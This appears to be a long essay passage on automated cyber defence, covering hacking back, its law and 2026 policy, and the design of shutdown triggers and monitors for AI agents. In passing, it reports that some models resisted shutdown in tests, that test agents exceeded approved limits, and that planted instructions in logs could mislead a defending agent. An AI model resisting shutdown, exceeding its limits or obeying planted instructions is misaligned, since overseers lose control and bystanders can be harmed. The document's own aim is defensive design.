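Some systems should be exempt from the severe responses, such as the computers in an emergency department or the accounts that administrators need in a crisis. It is safer to keep scanning these systems and have a person decide what to do than to exempt them from detection too. One of Bruneau's readers had told McAfee's software to skip svchost.exe, which might have avoided the problem but would also have helped malware, which often disguises itself as a Windows service. The exemption must also cover whatever these systems depend on. Exempting Railway's own machines would have achieved nothing while the directions for reaching them were on a suspended account.

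The last safeguard is a recovery procedure that the team has tested. It must not rely on anything that the response switches off, so a console that works over the network can't be the way to repair machines that the response has disconnected. The team can deliberately trigger the response on a few machines, restore them, and time how long it takes until people are working again. That measured time is the one to use in the ladder.

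### AI agents that choose the response

An ordinary tripwire always responds to the same condition in the same way, but an AI agent defending a network could choose its response. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found no such agents in operational use. The agents it studied learned by trial and error in simulated networks far simpler than real ones. The paper recommended that an agent's authority depend on how capable and trustworthy the agent is, with riskier decisions requiring more of both.

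The most impressive public results since then are in software repair. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched large programs for planted flaws and wrote fixes without human help. The seven finalists together found 54 flaws and correctly fixed 43. A fix had to leave the program working, so the contest penalised one kind of harmful response. But the organisers could test each fix before it affected real users, whereas nobody can test an agent's response first when it has to isolate a server during a break-in.

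Research on live responses still relies heavily on simulation. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), Castro and colleagues had language models defend a simulated network alongside agents trained by trial and error. The simulation deducts points when ordinary users cannot do their work, which gives an agent a reason to avoid needless blocking. The researchers argued that language models could explain their actions and adapt to new networks without expensive retraining. The simulation does not show how often such an agent would isolate a healthy machine in a real company, which would depend on that company's traffic and base rate of attacks.

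An agent could avoid some of the mistakes described above by checking further before it acted. For example, it might find that a supposed virus was a standard Windows file present on every computer in the building. But it would have to read logs and files that attackers can write to, and a planted instruction might cause it to lock out the wrong person. It may also respond differently to the same alarm at different times, so an alarm-only trial would predict its future behaviour less reliably than that of a fixed rule.

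OpenAI now advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to have their software check each proposed action against an approved scope. The software should refuse anything outside that scope, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to review, and keep logs. This advice resembles the "autonomy envelope" that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose for electricity grids, and it fits the ladder well. An agent could log and slow things down freely, isolate machines up to a cap, and ask a person before revoking access or deleting anything.

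OpenAI recommends that the system "fail closed" when no reviewer is available, meaning that the proposed action does not go ahead. This is clearly the safe choice when an agent is testing a customer's network for weaknesses, but when an agent is trying to remove an intruder, it leaves the intruder inside until a reviewer responds. The designer should therefore approve a holding action in advance for the hours when nobody is on duty.

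## Whether an automated defence may strike back at other systems

Of all the responses an automated tripwire can carry out, a counter-attack is the most like a mine's explosion. If an organisation's software disables a computer elsewhere on the internet, the organisation may never learn who owned that computer or what else stopped working, much as a soldier who buries a mine may never learn whom it harmed. An organisation that isolates one of its own laptops by mistake can reconnect it and apologise to the employee.

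An automatic counter-attack typically targets any machine that sends a certain kind of traffic. Many of these machines belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

### Why the origin of an attack is hard to establish

Every packet of data on the internet carries a sender's address, which the sending computer fills in. An attacker who only wants to flood a victim doesn't need a reply, so he can use somebody else's address. In a reflection attack, he sends small requests to thousands of public servers and gives the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. The servers appear to the victim to be attacking, though nobody has broken into them and their owners have at most configured them carelessly.

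A forged address is much less useful in a break-in, which requires a two-way exchange. Attackers instead work through machines they have hijacked or rented. Aspen Digital, in an essay on the law of hacking back, mentions cloud services, VPNs and botnets (groups of hijacked machines under one person's control). The victim then sees a genuine address, but it identifies only the last machine in the chain.

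Working out who controls that machine can take weeks. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials feared that Iraq was responsible. Investigators eventually traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained data copied from North Korean hacking tools, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

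Even with an accurate detector, an automated defence could mostly strike machines that belong to the attackers' victims. Suppose 99% of the machines the detector flags are sources of attack traffic, but attackers have hijacked 95% of the real sources. Only about 5% of automatic strikes would then hit a machine that belongs to an attacker.

### Snowden's account of MonsterMind

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said the agency was developing software that would scan internet traffic records for signs of an attack and block it, and that the software could also strike back without a person's involvement (retold in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA’s ‘MonsterMind’ Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers*). The NSA declined to comment,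 and Snowden is still the main public source for the programme.

Snowden warned that attackers could fake the origin of an attack. Somebody in China might make one appear to come from Russia, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Better tracing would identify the right country but not necessarily protect the hospital. If Russian hackers had launched the attack through the hospital's computers, a counter-attack on those computers would harm the patients just as much.

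In *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (Duck of Minerva, 2014), the ethicist Heather Roff treats the system as already in use and argues that it breaks the law of war. An attacker may hit an object only if doing so offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. As in the foresight argument against mines, a programmer cannot know those circumstances in advance, and also has to choose the strength of the response before knowing what it will be responding to.

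One could reply that software can check some circumstances before it acts, and that the law of war mostly doesn't apply to peacetime hacking. Roff anticipates the second reply and argues that other rules on the use of force would then apply. Her most practical point, which doesn't depend on either body of law, is that if the system can already block the attack, there is little reason to strike back before a person has looked at the attack.

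### Worms that acted on strangers' computers

In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. A week later another worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. Its unknown author programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

Welchia caused a lot of damage through the traffic it generated, not by mistaking other systems for attackers. It sent test messages to find new computers, and infected machines sent so many that they clogged whole networks. Before its expiry date, it disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the US Navy's internal network, and in September it shut down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours.

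BrickerBot, a program that appeared in 2017, broke into routers and cameras and wrecked their software. Its author wanted to stop criminals from recruiting insecure devices into botnets, and he claimed to have disabled more than 10 million. He also took some of the credit for an outage at Sierra Tel, a small Californian telephone company, whose customers had to have their modems repaired or replaced. Most of the devices may have been insecure, but the people who lost their internet service had not attacked anyone.

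### When a state may take countermeasures

Most governments accept that damaging computers in another country can break international law, though they disagree about how serious the damage has to be. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in answer to another state's unlawful act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001:

- The target must be a state that is responsible for the original wrong.
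- The purpose must be to make that state stop or repair the harm. Punishment is not a lawful purpose.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve armed force.
- The injured state must first call on the other to stop. It should also announce its countermeasure, though it can skip the announcement if the matter is urgent.

A program that analyses traffic can't establish that the first condition is met. If a criminal in Moscow floods an American company's servers with traffic, Russia isn't responsible unless it was directing him or had a legal duty to stop him, and governments disagree about whether that duty exists.

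According to the Commission's commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment does so "at its own risk", and if it is wrong about the attacker, its countermeasure is unlawful. In Snowden's example, the United States would owe Russia compensation even if everyone involved had acted in good faith.

The *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies these rules to hacking. It isn't binding, but government lawyers often consult it. Its second edition (2017) reserves countermeasures for states, so a company may not take them on its own initiative. It also prohibits countermeasures that violate obligations owed to third countries. That is a serious obstacle to automatic retaliation against a botnet, because the hijacked machines may be in sixty countries, and at most one or two of those governments will have been involved in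 the attack.

A state can sometimes plead necessity instead, which doesn't require it to identify the attacker. It must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, have no other way to prevent it, and avoid seriously harming another country's essential interests. A government might meet this test if it disabled a foreign server seconds before a national blackout, but it would not if it did so to stop a flood of traffic that would take a ministry's website offline for an hour.

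### Cyber booby traps

Some counter-attacks start only when an intruder triggers them. The *Tallinn Manual* also has a rule on these, which forbids cyber booby traps connected with certain protected objects in an armed conflict. The definition comes from the law on mines, so a trap counts only if it is designed to kill or injure. In the manual's example, an employee of a water plant opens an email attachment that seems to come from his doctor. The attachment shuts down the purification system, and people fall ill. The trap is illegal because it appears to be connected with medical care.

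A decoy file that wipes the computer of whoever steals it is not a booby trap in this sense, because its designer doesn't mean to injure anyone. The rule therefore doesn't cover the most likely accident, in which a thief stores the file on a hijacked hospital server and the file wipes that server. In wartime, the general ban on indiscriminate weapons might cover this case. The manual applies that ban to malware but would permit a program that spreads widely and damages only particular enemy equipment.

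### What a company may do

In the United States, the main obstacle for private defenders is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and intentionally damaging one by knowingly sending code. Aspen Digital assesses eight tactics under this law, including the five below.

| Tactic | Where it takes effect | Aspen Digital's assessment |
|---|---|---|
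| Decoys that raise an alarm | The defender's network | Permissible |
| Data that encrypts itself when somebody steals it | The defender's data | Permissible |
| A beacon that reports where a stolen file went | Wherever the thief puts the file | Likely impermissible |
| A booby trap that wipes the computer holding the file | Wherever the thief puts the file | Likely impermissible |
| Flooding the attacker's network | The apparent attacker's network | Likely impermissible |

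Aspen Digital notes that a company using the beacon or the booby trap could argue that it never accessed the thief's computer, because the thief carried the file there himself. The Brineys could have argued similarly that the burglar set off their spring gun himself, but the court held them liable anyway. A court might still be more lenient towards a beacon that only reports an address than towards code that destroys data.

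The law is uncertain partly because so few cases reach court. Lin explains in *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016) that to prosecute a company for hacking back, prosecutors would probably need the original hacker to come forward as a victim, which he is unlikely to do. In practice, a company is most likely to face legal trouble when it hits the wrong system, because the innocent owner of that system has less reason to stay silent.

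Companies can lawfully act against other systems if they get a court order first. Aspen Digital describes how Microsoft obtained an order in 2020 to disable the servers that controlled Trickbot, a large malware network. In September 2025, Microsoft used another order to seize 338 websites belonging to a service that stole passwords.

Court approval reduces the risk to bystanders but doesn't remove it. Criminals had been using a company called No-IP to direct their malware, and in June 2014 a judge let Microsoft take control of 23 of the company's internet domains. Microsoft was supposed to filter out the criminal addresses and let the rest through, but its system failed under the load, and No-IP estimated that 1.8 million customers lost service. A judge and a large legal team had considered this action in advance, which is far more scrutiny than an automatic counter-attack would get.

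### The case for striking back

The police rarely help the victims of hacking. Lin cites an FBI official who admitted in 2015 that the bureau often advised ransomware victims to pay. He also describes, without endorsing it, the argument that citizens gave up the right to use force in exchange for the state's protection, so part of that right may return to them if the state can't protect them online.

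This argument might justify force against the hacker, but it is weaker against the owner of a hijacked router, who made the same bargain with the state and has not broken it. A defender could answer that people may sometimes defend themselves even against someone who endangers them without being at fault, and that a hijacked router poses this kind of danger. On that view, a victim doesn't have to suffer a ruinous attack merely because its source is blameless.

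Self-defence covers only the force that is needed, and a victim who can block traffic from an attacking router doesn't need to break the router. A server poses no danger if it only seems to be attacking because somebody forged its address.

Supporters also cite speed. Automatic blocking is often justified because floods end before a person can respond, but this also counts against automatic retaliation. Kello's *Private Sector Cyberweapons* treats an action outside the defender's network as defence only if it interferes with a threat that is still active. By that definition, a counter-attack 40 seconds after the start of a 35-second flood is not defence.

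Thefts are usually slower. A bill now before the US Senate justifies private counter-attacks by noting that criminals can steal, launder and cash out digital money around the world "within hours". That is too fast for most courts, but an official on duty would have time to approve a response.

The other main argument for striking back is deterrence. Hackers who expect to lose their servers or their anonymity might choose another victim or stop hacking. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in 2013 that victims should be able to use their own resources, under government oversight, to identify the people robbing them.

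An automatic strike on a hijacked machine does the hacker very little harm, because he can hijack another. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure argued, in discussing MonsterMind, that counter-attacks work only on opponents with something to lose. He thought North Korea had almost nothing online worth hitting, and that the NSA would achieve more by spending the money on finding and fixing software flaws.

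There is good evidence that counter-attacks can hurt ransomware gangs. In February 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active of these gangs, and embarrassed it in front of its criminal customers. But the police had spent months preparing, and much of the effect came from knowing exactly whose servers they were taking, so the operation is poor evidence for automating counter-attacks.

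### The danger of escalation

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* observes that decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. A counter-attack therefore need not start a war. But the article attributes the restraint partly to human operators, who could pause, redirect or abort an operation, and an automatic system would remove that safeguard.

Two automatic systems could also keep triggering each other. If each side's software responds with 20% more force than it received, the tenth response is about six times as strong as the original attack. A third country could start the exchange by forging one attack, much as a stranger can lock somebody out of an account by entering wrong passwords. Designers could cap the responses, but neither side could see the other's cap.

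Kello concludes that private counter-attacks would have significant benefits but notably greater risks to defenders, bystanders and international stability. He relies on argument because nobody has systematic data on how often counter-attacks hit the wrong machine. The balance should be worse for automatic counter-attacks, which carry the same risks with fewer checks.

### American policy in 2026

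The Trump administration published a new cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, promising to adopt AI agents to expand "network defense and disruption". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports that the strategy also offers companies new incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. The promise about agents covers both defence and disruption, although blocking an intruder and breaking into their servers raise very different legal questions. It does not specify whether a person would have to approve each disruption.

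The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, August 2026) creates a programme in which vetted American companies may hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. A director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They cannot approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

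These rules exclude a system that picks its own targets and strikes back. A company could still use AI agents within an approved operation, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the agents may exceed the approved limits faster than people can supervise them. Some of the UK AI Security Institute's test agents had already exceeded their limits in July.

The memorandum protects bystanders unevenly. A company that finds it has exceeded its approval must stop, limit the damage and report, but the examples given all involve hitting Americans or computers in the United States. A clinic in Brazil would be covered only if the approved plan had excluded it. The memorandum also assumes that a foreign group does not belong to a government unless there is clear intelligence that it does. Since attackers hide such links, this assumption makes a company more likely to hit a state's hackers by accident,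 which is the mistake most likely to cause an international crisis.

It isn't clear how many companies will take part. No court has tested the memorandum's legal basis, a law-enforcement exception in the computer-crime law (Hardy, 2026, *Missed the Marque*). Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects large companies to avoid such poorly defined risks. By mid-October the government was preparing to appoint the programme's leaders but had not decided how to pay or protect the companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*.

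Senator Mike Lee introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. Governments used letters of marque to let private ships attack foreign ones, until most European powers gave up the practice in 1856. Under the bill, the president could license companies to attack foreign hackers on a public list and reward them from the money they recover. Licensed companies would have to post a bond and keep a log of their activities for five years.

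The bill does not require officials to approve each operation, and it bars operations against Americans only if the company acts "knowingly". It also blocks lawsuits over any act the licence expressly authorises, so a bystander might have nobody to sue. The National (2026) quotes a supporter of licensing who answered worries about wrong targets by saying that people "go rogue all the time already". They do, but that is hardly a reason to give them immunity. Hardy says the bill is going nowhere.

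### Japan's approval procedure

Japan passed two laws on "active cyber defence" in May 2025. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) explains that the laws allow the authorities to enter and neutralise computers that attackers are using, before serious harm occurs. These powers took effect on 1 October 2026. Ziegler's *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (2026) reports that, at the end of that month, the government said it would use such measures in response to a rise in attacks.

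Only designated police officers and, in the most serious cases, the armed forces may use the powers. They normally need prior approval from an independent oversight commission, which Japan set up in April 2026. If there is no time to ask, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. Before acting on a computer abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister.

The consultation will matter in most cases, because 99.4% of the attack packets that Japanese agencies recorded had foreign source addresses. Some of those addresses will be forged, and many others will belong to hijacked machines. Japan's planned power to collect communications data would help officials tell forged addresses from hijacked machines, but it may not take effect until November 2027. For about a year, officials may therefore have to decide on less evidence than the law's designers intended whether to disable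 a foreign computer.

The emergency exception is sensible for an attack on a power grid, but it could become routine if officials treat every attack as urgent. The commission could guard against this by publishing how often officials act first and how often it later finds they were wrong.

### When an automatic response could be acceptable

The objections to mines suggest four conditions for any automatic response outside the defender's own systems:

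- Somebody with legal authority over the affected computer has agreed to the response or ordered it. This could be the owner, a provider acting under a contract or a court.
- The trigger relies on evidence from that computer which a stranger cannot easily forge. A source address alone is not enough.
- The response would be acceptable even if the owner were innocent, because the owner usually will be.
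- The permission covers a defined set of machines and a fixed period, and a person can stop the response at any time.

Some existing practices meet all four. Many internet providers let a customer who is being flooded with traffic send an automatic request to discard everything sent to one of the customer's addresses. The provider's routers discard it, so the response takes place outside the customer's network. But the provider has agreed to this and accepts requests only for addresses that the customer controls, so a false trigger takes only the customer offline.

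The FBI came close to meeting the conditions in an operation against PlugX, a spying program that hackers working for China had installed on computers around the world. The infected computers regularly contacted a server for instructions, and French police and the security company Sekoia had gained control of that server. Through it, the FBI sent PlugX's own command to delete itself to about 4,200 computers in the United States. The FBI had court warrants with an end date and had tested that the command did not affect anything else on the computer. The owners learned of the deletion only afterwards, so their protection depended on the judge and on how well the FBI had tested the command.

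Welchia also removed malware from strangers' computers, but nobody had authorised it, it entered machines that Blaster had never infected, and its author could not call it back. A program that floods, wipes or disables whatever seems to be attacking also fails the third condition, however accurate its detector is.

A state at war has the strongest claim to an exception, because it may lawfully destroy an enemy's military server. It could identify the server in advance and program its defence to strike it as soon as an attack begins. Even then, someone would have to keep checking what else the server was running, because the enemy's army might since have moved a hospital's records onto it.

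## Designing automatic shutdown of AI systems

A company has the right to switch off its own AI systems, so a shutdown trigger raises few of the legal problems of a counter-attack. A shutdown mostly harms the company's customers. Before enabling the trigger, a designer has to decide what will stop, what state it will be left in, what happens if the monitoring signal is lost, and who may restart it.

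### What stops

| What stops | What the stop can contain | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A single bad command | Usually nobody, because the agent can try another way |
| One agent | A hijacked or confused agent | Whoever is waiting for its work |
| All of a company's agents | A fault or planted instruction that they share | The whole company |
| A model, for every customer | A dangerous flaw in the model | Every customer, however harmless their use |
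| A data centre | Anything running there, even if nobody has identified it | Every tenant, including those who don't use AI |

The smallest shutdown that contains the threat is normally the right one. A larger shutdown makes sense when other systems or tests probably share the cause, as when the UK's AI Security Institute ended all its related tests after an alert about one of them.

It also helps to ask how the harm would happen. A developer might switch off every running copy of its model when the model's files start leaving the data centre, but the thief isn't using the customers' copies. Cutting the storage system's outgoing connections would stop the copying more directly, and customers might never notice. Shutting down the model makes more sense when the model itself is doing the damage.

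### The state it stops in

A safe state is one in which an operator can leave a stopped system without further harm. Shutting a system down does not always put it in a safe state. When an earthquake hit Japan in March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and all three reactors melted down after the tsunami that followed knocked out power to their cooling systems.

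An AI agent that is stopped partway through a task can leave a similar but smaller mess. Suppose an agent is converting 10 million customer records to a new format in 1,000 batches, and a tripwire stops it during batch 430. About 4.3 million records are in the new format and the rest are in the old one. Any program that expects a single format will crash or misread some of the records.

Databases offer a partial remedy, the transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops halfway through a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. But engineers rarely put 10 million records into one transaction, because it could block other users for hours. A transaction also cannot take back an email or a payment that has already gone to another company. Freezing the agent can be worse than stopping it, because an agent that freezes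 while holding a lock on the orders table keeps everyone else from taking orders.

A better design lets the agent finish its current batch and then stops it. Suppose finishing takes 30 seconds, and an abrupt stop would add $19,800 in repairs whether or not the threat was real. Only 0.9% of alarms from the fleet tripwire described earlier are real, so an abrupt stop is justified only if a real threat would do more than $2.2 million of damage in those 30 seconds. If half the alarms were real, the threshold would be $39,600.

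This calculation assumes that the batch is harmless. If the trigger fired because the agent was corrupting records, finishing the batch would corrupt thousands more. Whoever approves the job should mark the stopping points in advance, set a time limit for reaching one, and list the alarms that override both.

Automatic shutdown is harder to design for a model that a hospital relies on, because the developer can't choose the safe state alone. A hospital might use a model to draft 400 discharge letters a day, each of which would take a doctor 15 minutes to write. If the developer shut the model down, the hospital would have to find 100 hours of doctors' time every day. It could probably manage for an afternoon by postponing other work. After a week, patients who were ready to go home would be occupying beds that others needed.

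Keeping an older model available would help, unless it has the same flaw. The developer may not know that the hospital depends on the model, since many customers buy access through another software company. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) tells organisations to have their own plan for a shutdown. The hospital would need a manual procedure that staff have practised and a decision about which work to drop first.

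### When the monitoring signal disappears

A shutdown trigger that sends a stop command fails if the command can't get through. One solution is to give each agent an access key that expires after a few seconds unless the monitor renews it. Trains have used this principle since the 1870s. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so they engage if a hose bursts. The expiry also works without the agent's cooperation, which matters because some models have resisted shutdown in tests.

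This design adds a new source of false triggers, because renewals can get lost. Suppose the monitor renews each key every 10 seconds and 1% of the renewals get lost. If a single missed renewal stops an agent, each agent will stop about 86 times a day. If stopping an agent takes three missed renewals in a row, each agent will stop about once every four months, though a fleet of 2,000 will still have about 17 stops a day. But waiting for three also means that an agent that has lost its monitor can carry on for up to half a minute.

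That estimate treats the losses as unrelated, which they won't be if the monitor itself breaks. On 4 October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres. The company also ran servers elsewhere that the rest of the internet used to look up its addresses. Each was designed to withdraw if it lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that its own connection was bad and users would be better served by another server. This rule worked well for a single server, but that day they all lost contact and withdrew, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. According to the company's engineers, the outage also broke many of the tools they would normally have used to fix it.

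A designer can treat the loss of one agent's signal differently from the loss of every signal at once. If one signal disappears, stopping that agent causes little disruption. If they all disappear, the monitor has probably failed, and stopping every agent would shut down all the work as well. Letting the agents carry on as usual isn't safe either, because an attacker might have disabled the monitor to work unobserved. A reasonable compromise is to let the agents read data and finish harmless work, but not delete anything, make payments or send anything outside the company until the monitor returns or a person takes over. An attacker can still cause disruption by cutting the signals, but much less than if every agent stopped.

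### Who may restart it

Under European machinery law, releasing an emergency stop button "must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting", so somebody has to take a second, deliberate step to restart it. The same rule suits an AI system, because an alarm can stop while its cause remains.

For a single agent, the user or the engineer on duty can approve a restart. For a model with millions of users, the developer should name the person who approves it in advance, and that person's bonus should not depend on the model's sales. The person needs evidence that the data is in a known condition, and that staff have removed the cause or the trigger was wrong. False triggers need a quicker review. If a developer can show within five minutes that a sensor broke, customers shouldn't have to wait three days for a full investigation.

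Reverting to the previous version of a system can make a failure worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Staff had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers, and obsolete code on the eighth began sending large numbers of unintended orders. Staff responded by removing the new software from the other seven, which activated the obsolete code there as well. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

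Restarting too quickly can also cause problems. Facebook's engineers brought services back gradually in 2021 because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged equipment or overloaded the software. An AI company could likewise restart a few agents, check their work and then double the number.

### Sensible triggers that failed together

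Three well-documented failures, two in stock markets and one in an electricity grid, involved automatic stops that were each defensible on their own.

On 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day. The index fell 5% that afternoon and reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell through both limits in less than 15 minutes of trading, reaching 7% within a few minutes of the restart.

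The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening. It maintained that the breaker hadn't caused the slump, but acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell as the index neared the limit. An investor who expects to be unable to sell until the next day has a good reason to sell now, and the selling brings the halt closer. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, the 15-minute pause served mostly as a warning that trading was about to stop for the day.

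American thresholds are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the first halted trading on four days, and the market never reached the second. The wider gap may have helped, but emergency action by the Federal Reserve may have too, so this is weak evidence for any particular spacing.

Customers of an AI service could cause a similar rush. If they know that one more incident will shut a model down, they may hurry to finish their remaining jobs and copy all their data. A monitor that looks for unusual traffic could easily flag the extra traffic as an attack.

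American exchanges pause trading in individual securities. In 2015, trading in a security stopped for five minutes if its price stayed at a set limit for 15 seconds. For the most heavily traded securities, the limit was usually 5% above or below the recent average price, and wider just after the opening. On 24 August, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, there were 1,278 of these pauses in 471 securities, or nearly three each, according to SEC staff.

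Many of the pauses hit exchange-traded funds. Such a fund owns a basket of shares and is itself traded like a share. Professional traders keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, trading in many shares had paused or started late, so the traders could not tell what the baskets were worth or reliably sell the shares in them, and many backed away. The price of one large dividend fund briefly fell about 35%, although the shares it owned had fallen far less. The SEC's staff described this pattern but did not prove its cause, and a rush of sell orders at the opening certainly contributed.

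The pauses gave buyers of each security time to think, but they also removed the prices that buyers of other securities needed. Exchanges later changed the rules so that trading resumes through an auction on the security's main exchange, even if that takes longer than five minutes.

When AI agents check each other's work, stopping one can disrupt the others. If a tripwire halts the agent that verifies invoices but not the one that pays them, the second may pay invoices unchecked, or treat every unverified invoice as suspicious and halt too. The designer needs a list of which agents depend on which, and some of them should stop together.

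On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The grid collapsed in under 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official account from the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Power stations disconnect when the voltage gets too high, because high voltage could wreck their equipment. Many of them also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work and raises the voltage when there is too much of it. When such a station disconnects, the voltage rises for all the others.

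At 12:32:57, Spain's grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada after a transformer tripped. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. The first three losses totaled 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain eventually lost, according to Digital Substation.

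Spain's grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026), power stations were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440. A station could therefore trip at a voltage the operator still considered acceptable, or barely above it. ENTSO-E's panel also found many protection settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

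The last automatic defence, which cuts off customers when generation runs short, worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse because it was built for a different emergency. Cutting off customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The mild response was manual. Staff in Spain had to switch on shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. They had disconnected some earlier that day, when oscillations in the grid made the voltage too low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest. The drastic response took a fraction of a second and the mild one took minutes, when the mild one should have been faster. Restoring the supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

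AI services could pass an overload along in much the same way. Suppose three companies each run a model at 100 units of work, with capacity for 120. If one shuts down and its customers split evenly between the other two, each of those receives 150 units. Most people still get an answer if the two remaining services each turn away the extra 30 units, but all three services end up down if the remaining two are set to shut off completely when overloaded.

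Two rules can also be based on opposite interpretations of the same numbers. The earlier cap of 100 halts an hour for the agent fleet is based on the assumption that a sudden surge means a faulty rule. Suppose another engineer assumes that a surge means an attack, and adds a trigger that stops the whole fleet at 80 halts an hour. If a bad update causes a surge, the fleet will shut down before the cap takes effect. The whole-fleet trigger needs evidence other than the number of halts, such as proof that several agents received the same planted instruction.

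IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in chemical plants and refineries, requires designers to list any states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as many vessels venting into one flare stack at once. A team running AI agents could make a similar list, then set off its triggers in combination during a test.

### How readily should a shutdown trigger fire?

Under the firing rule described earlier, even a small probability of a threat justifies a shutdown if missing that threat could be catastrophic. A designer who follows this rule should set a low threshold and accept the false triggers.

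People switch off safety devices that keep interrupting them. On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. The airport had software to warn controllers when an aircraft was too low. American investigators found that the aviation authority had deliberately disabled it within 54 nautical miles of the radar to stop nuisance alarms, so it worked only in a one-mile-wide ring beyond that. The Guam software only raised an alarm, but factory workers also disable devices that stop their machines. In 2006 Germany's accident insurers estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time. Many did so because the devices interfered with ordinary work, not because they were faulty.

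A shutdown trigger gives no protection while it is off, so a less sensitive trigger can catch more threats overall if operators disable it less often. If a sensitive trigger catches 99% of threats while it is on, but operators disable it 20% of the time, it catches about 79% overall. A less sensitive one that catches 90% and is off only 2% of the time catches about 88%. These rates are invented, and a designer would need to find out how often operators actually disable each trigger.

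Nuclear plant operators, however, generally leave their very sensitive automatic shutdowns armed. This is partly because the American regulator treats unplanned shutdowns as a sign of poor safety and gives extra scrutiny to any reactor with more than three in 7,000 hours of operation, so operators have to find the cause of each one. American reactors went from several automatic shutdowns a year each in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s, while keeping the protection in place.

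IEC 61511 requires designers to show how often a shutdown system may fail when it is needed, and to state the highest acceptable rate of false shutdowns. But the standard grades systems only on failures to shut down, and lets the owner set the limit on false shutdowns.

Engineers often reduce both missed threats and false alarms by using three sensors and shutting the system down when at least two detect a threat. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of threats and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless checks, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

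| Arrangement | Threats missed | Harmless checks that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, stop if either fires | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two sensors, stop only if both fire | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, stop if any two fire | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If one error in twenty affected all three sensors at once, the figures in the last row would rise to about 0.08%. That is still far better than one sensor, but classifiers with similar training would probably share many more of their errors. To detect the theft of a model, the three sensors might monitor the volume of outgoing data, unscheduled reads of the model's files, and changes to the security settings.

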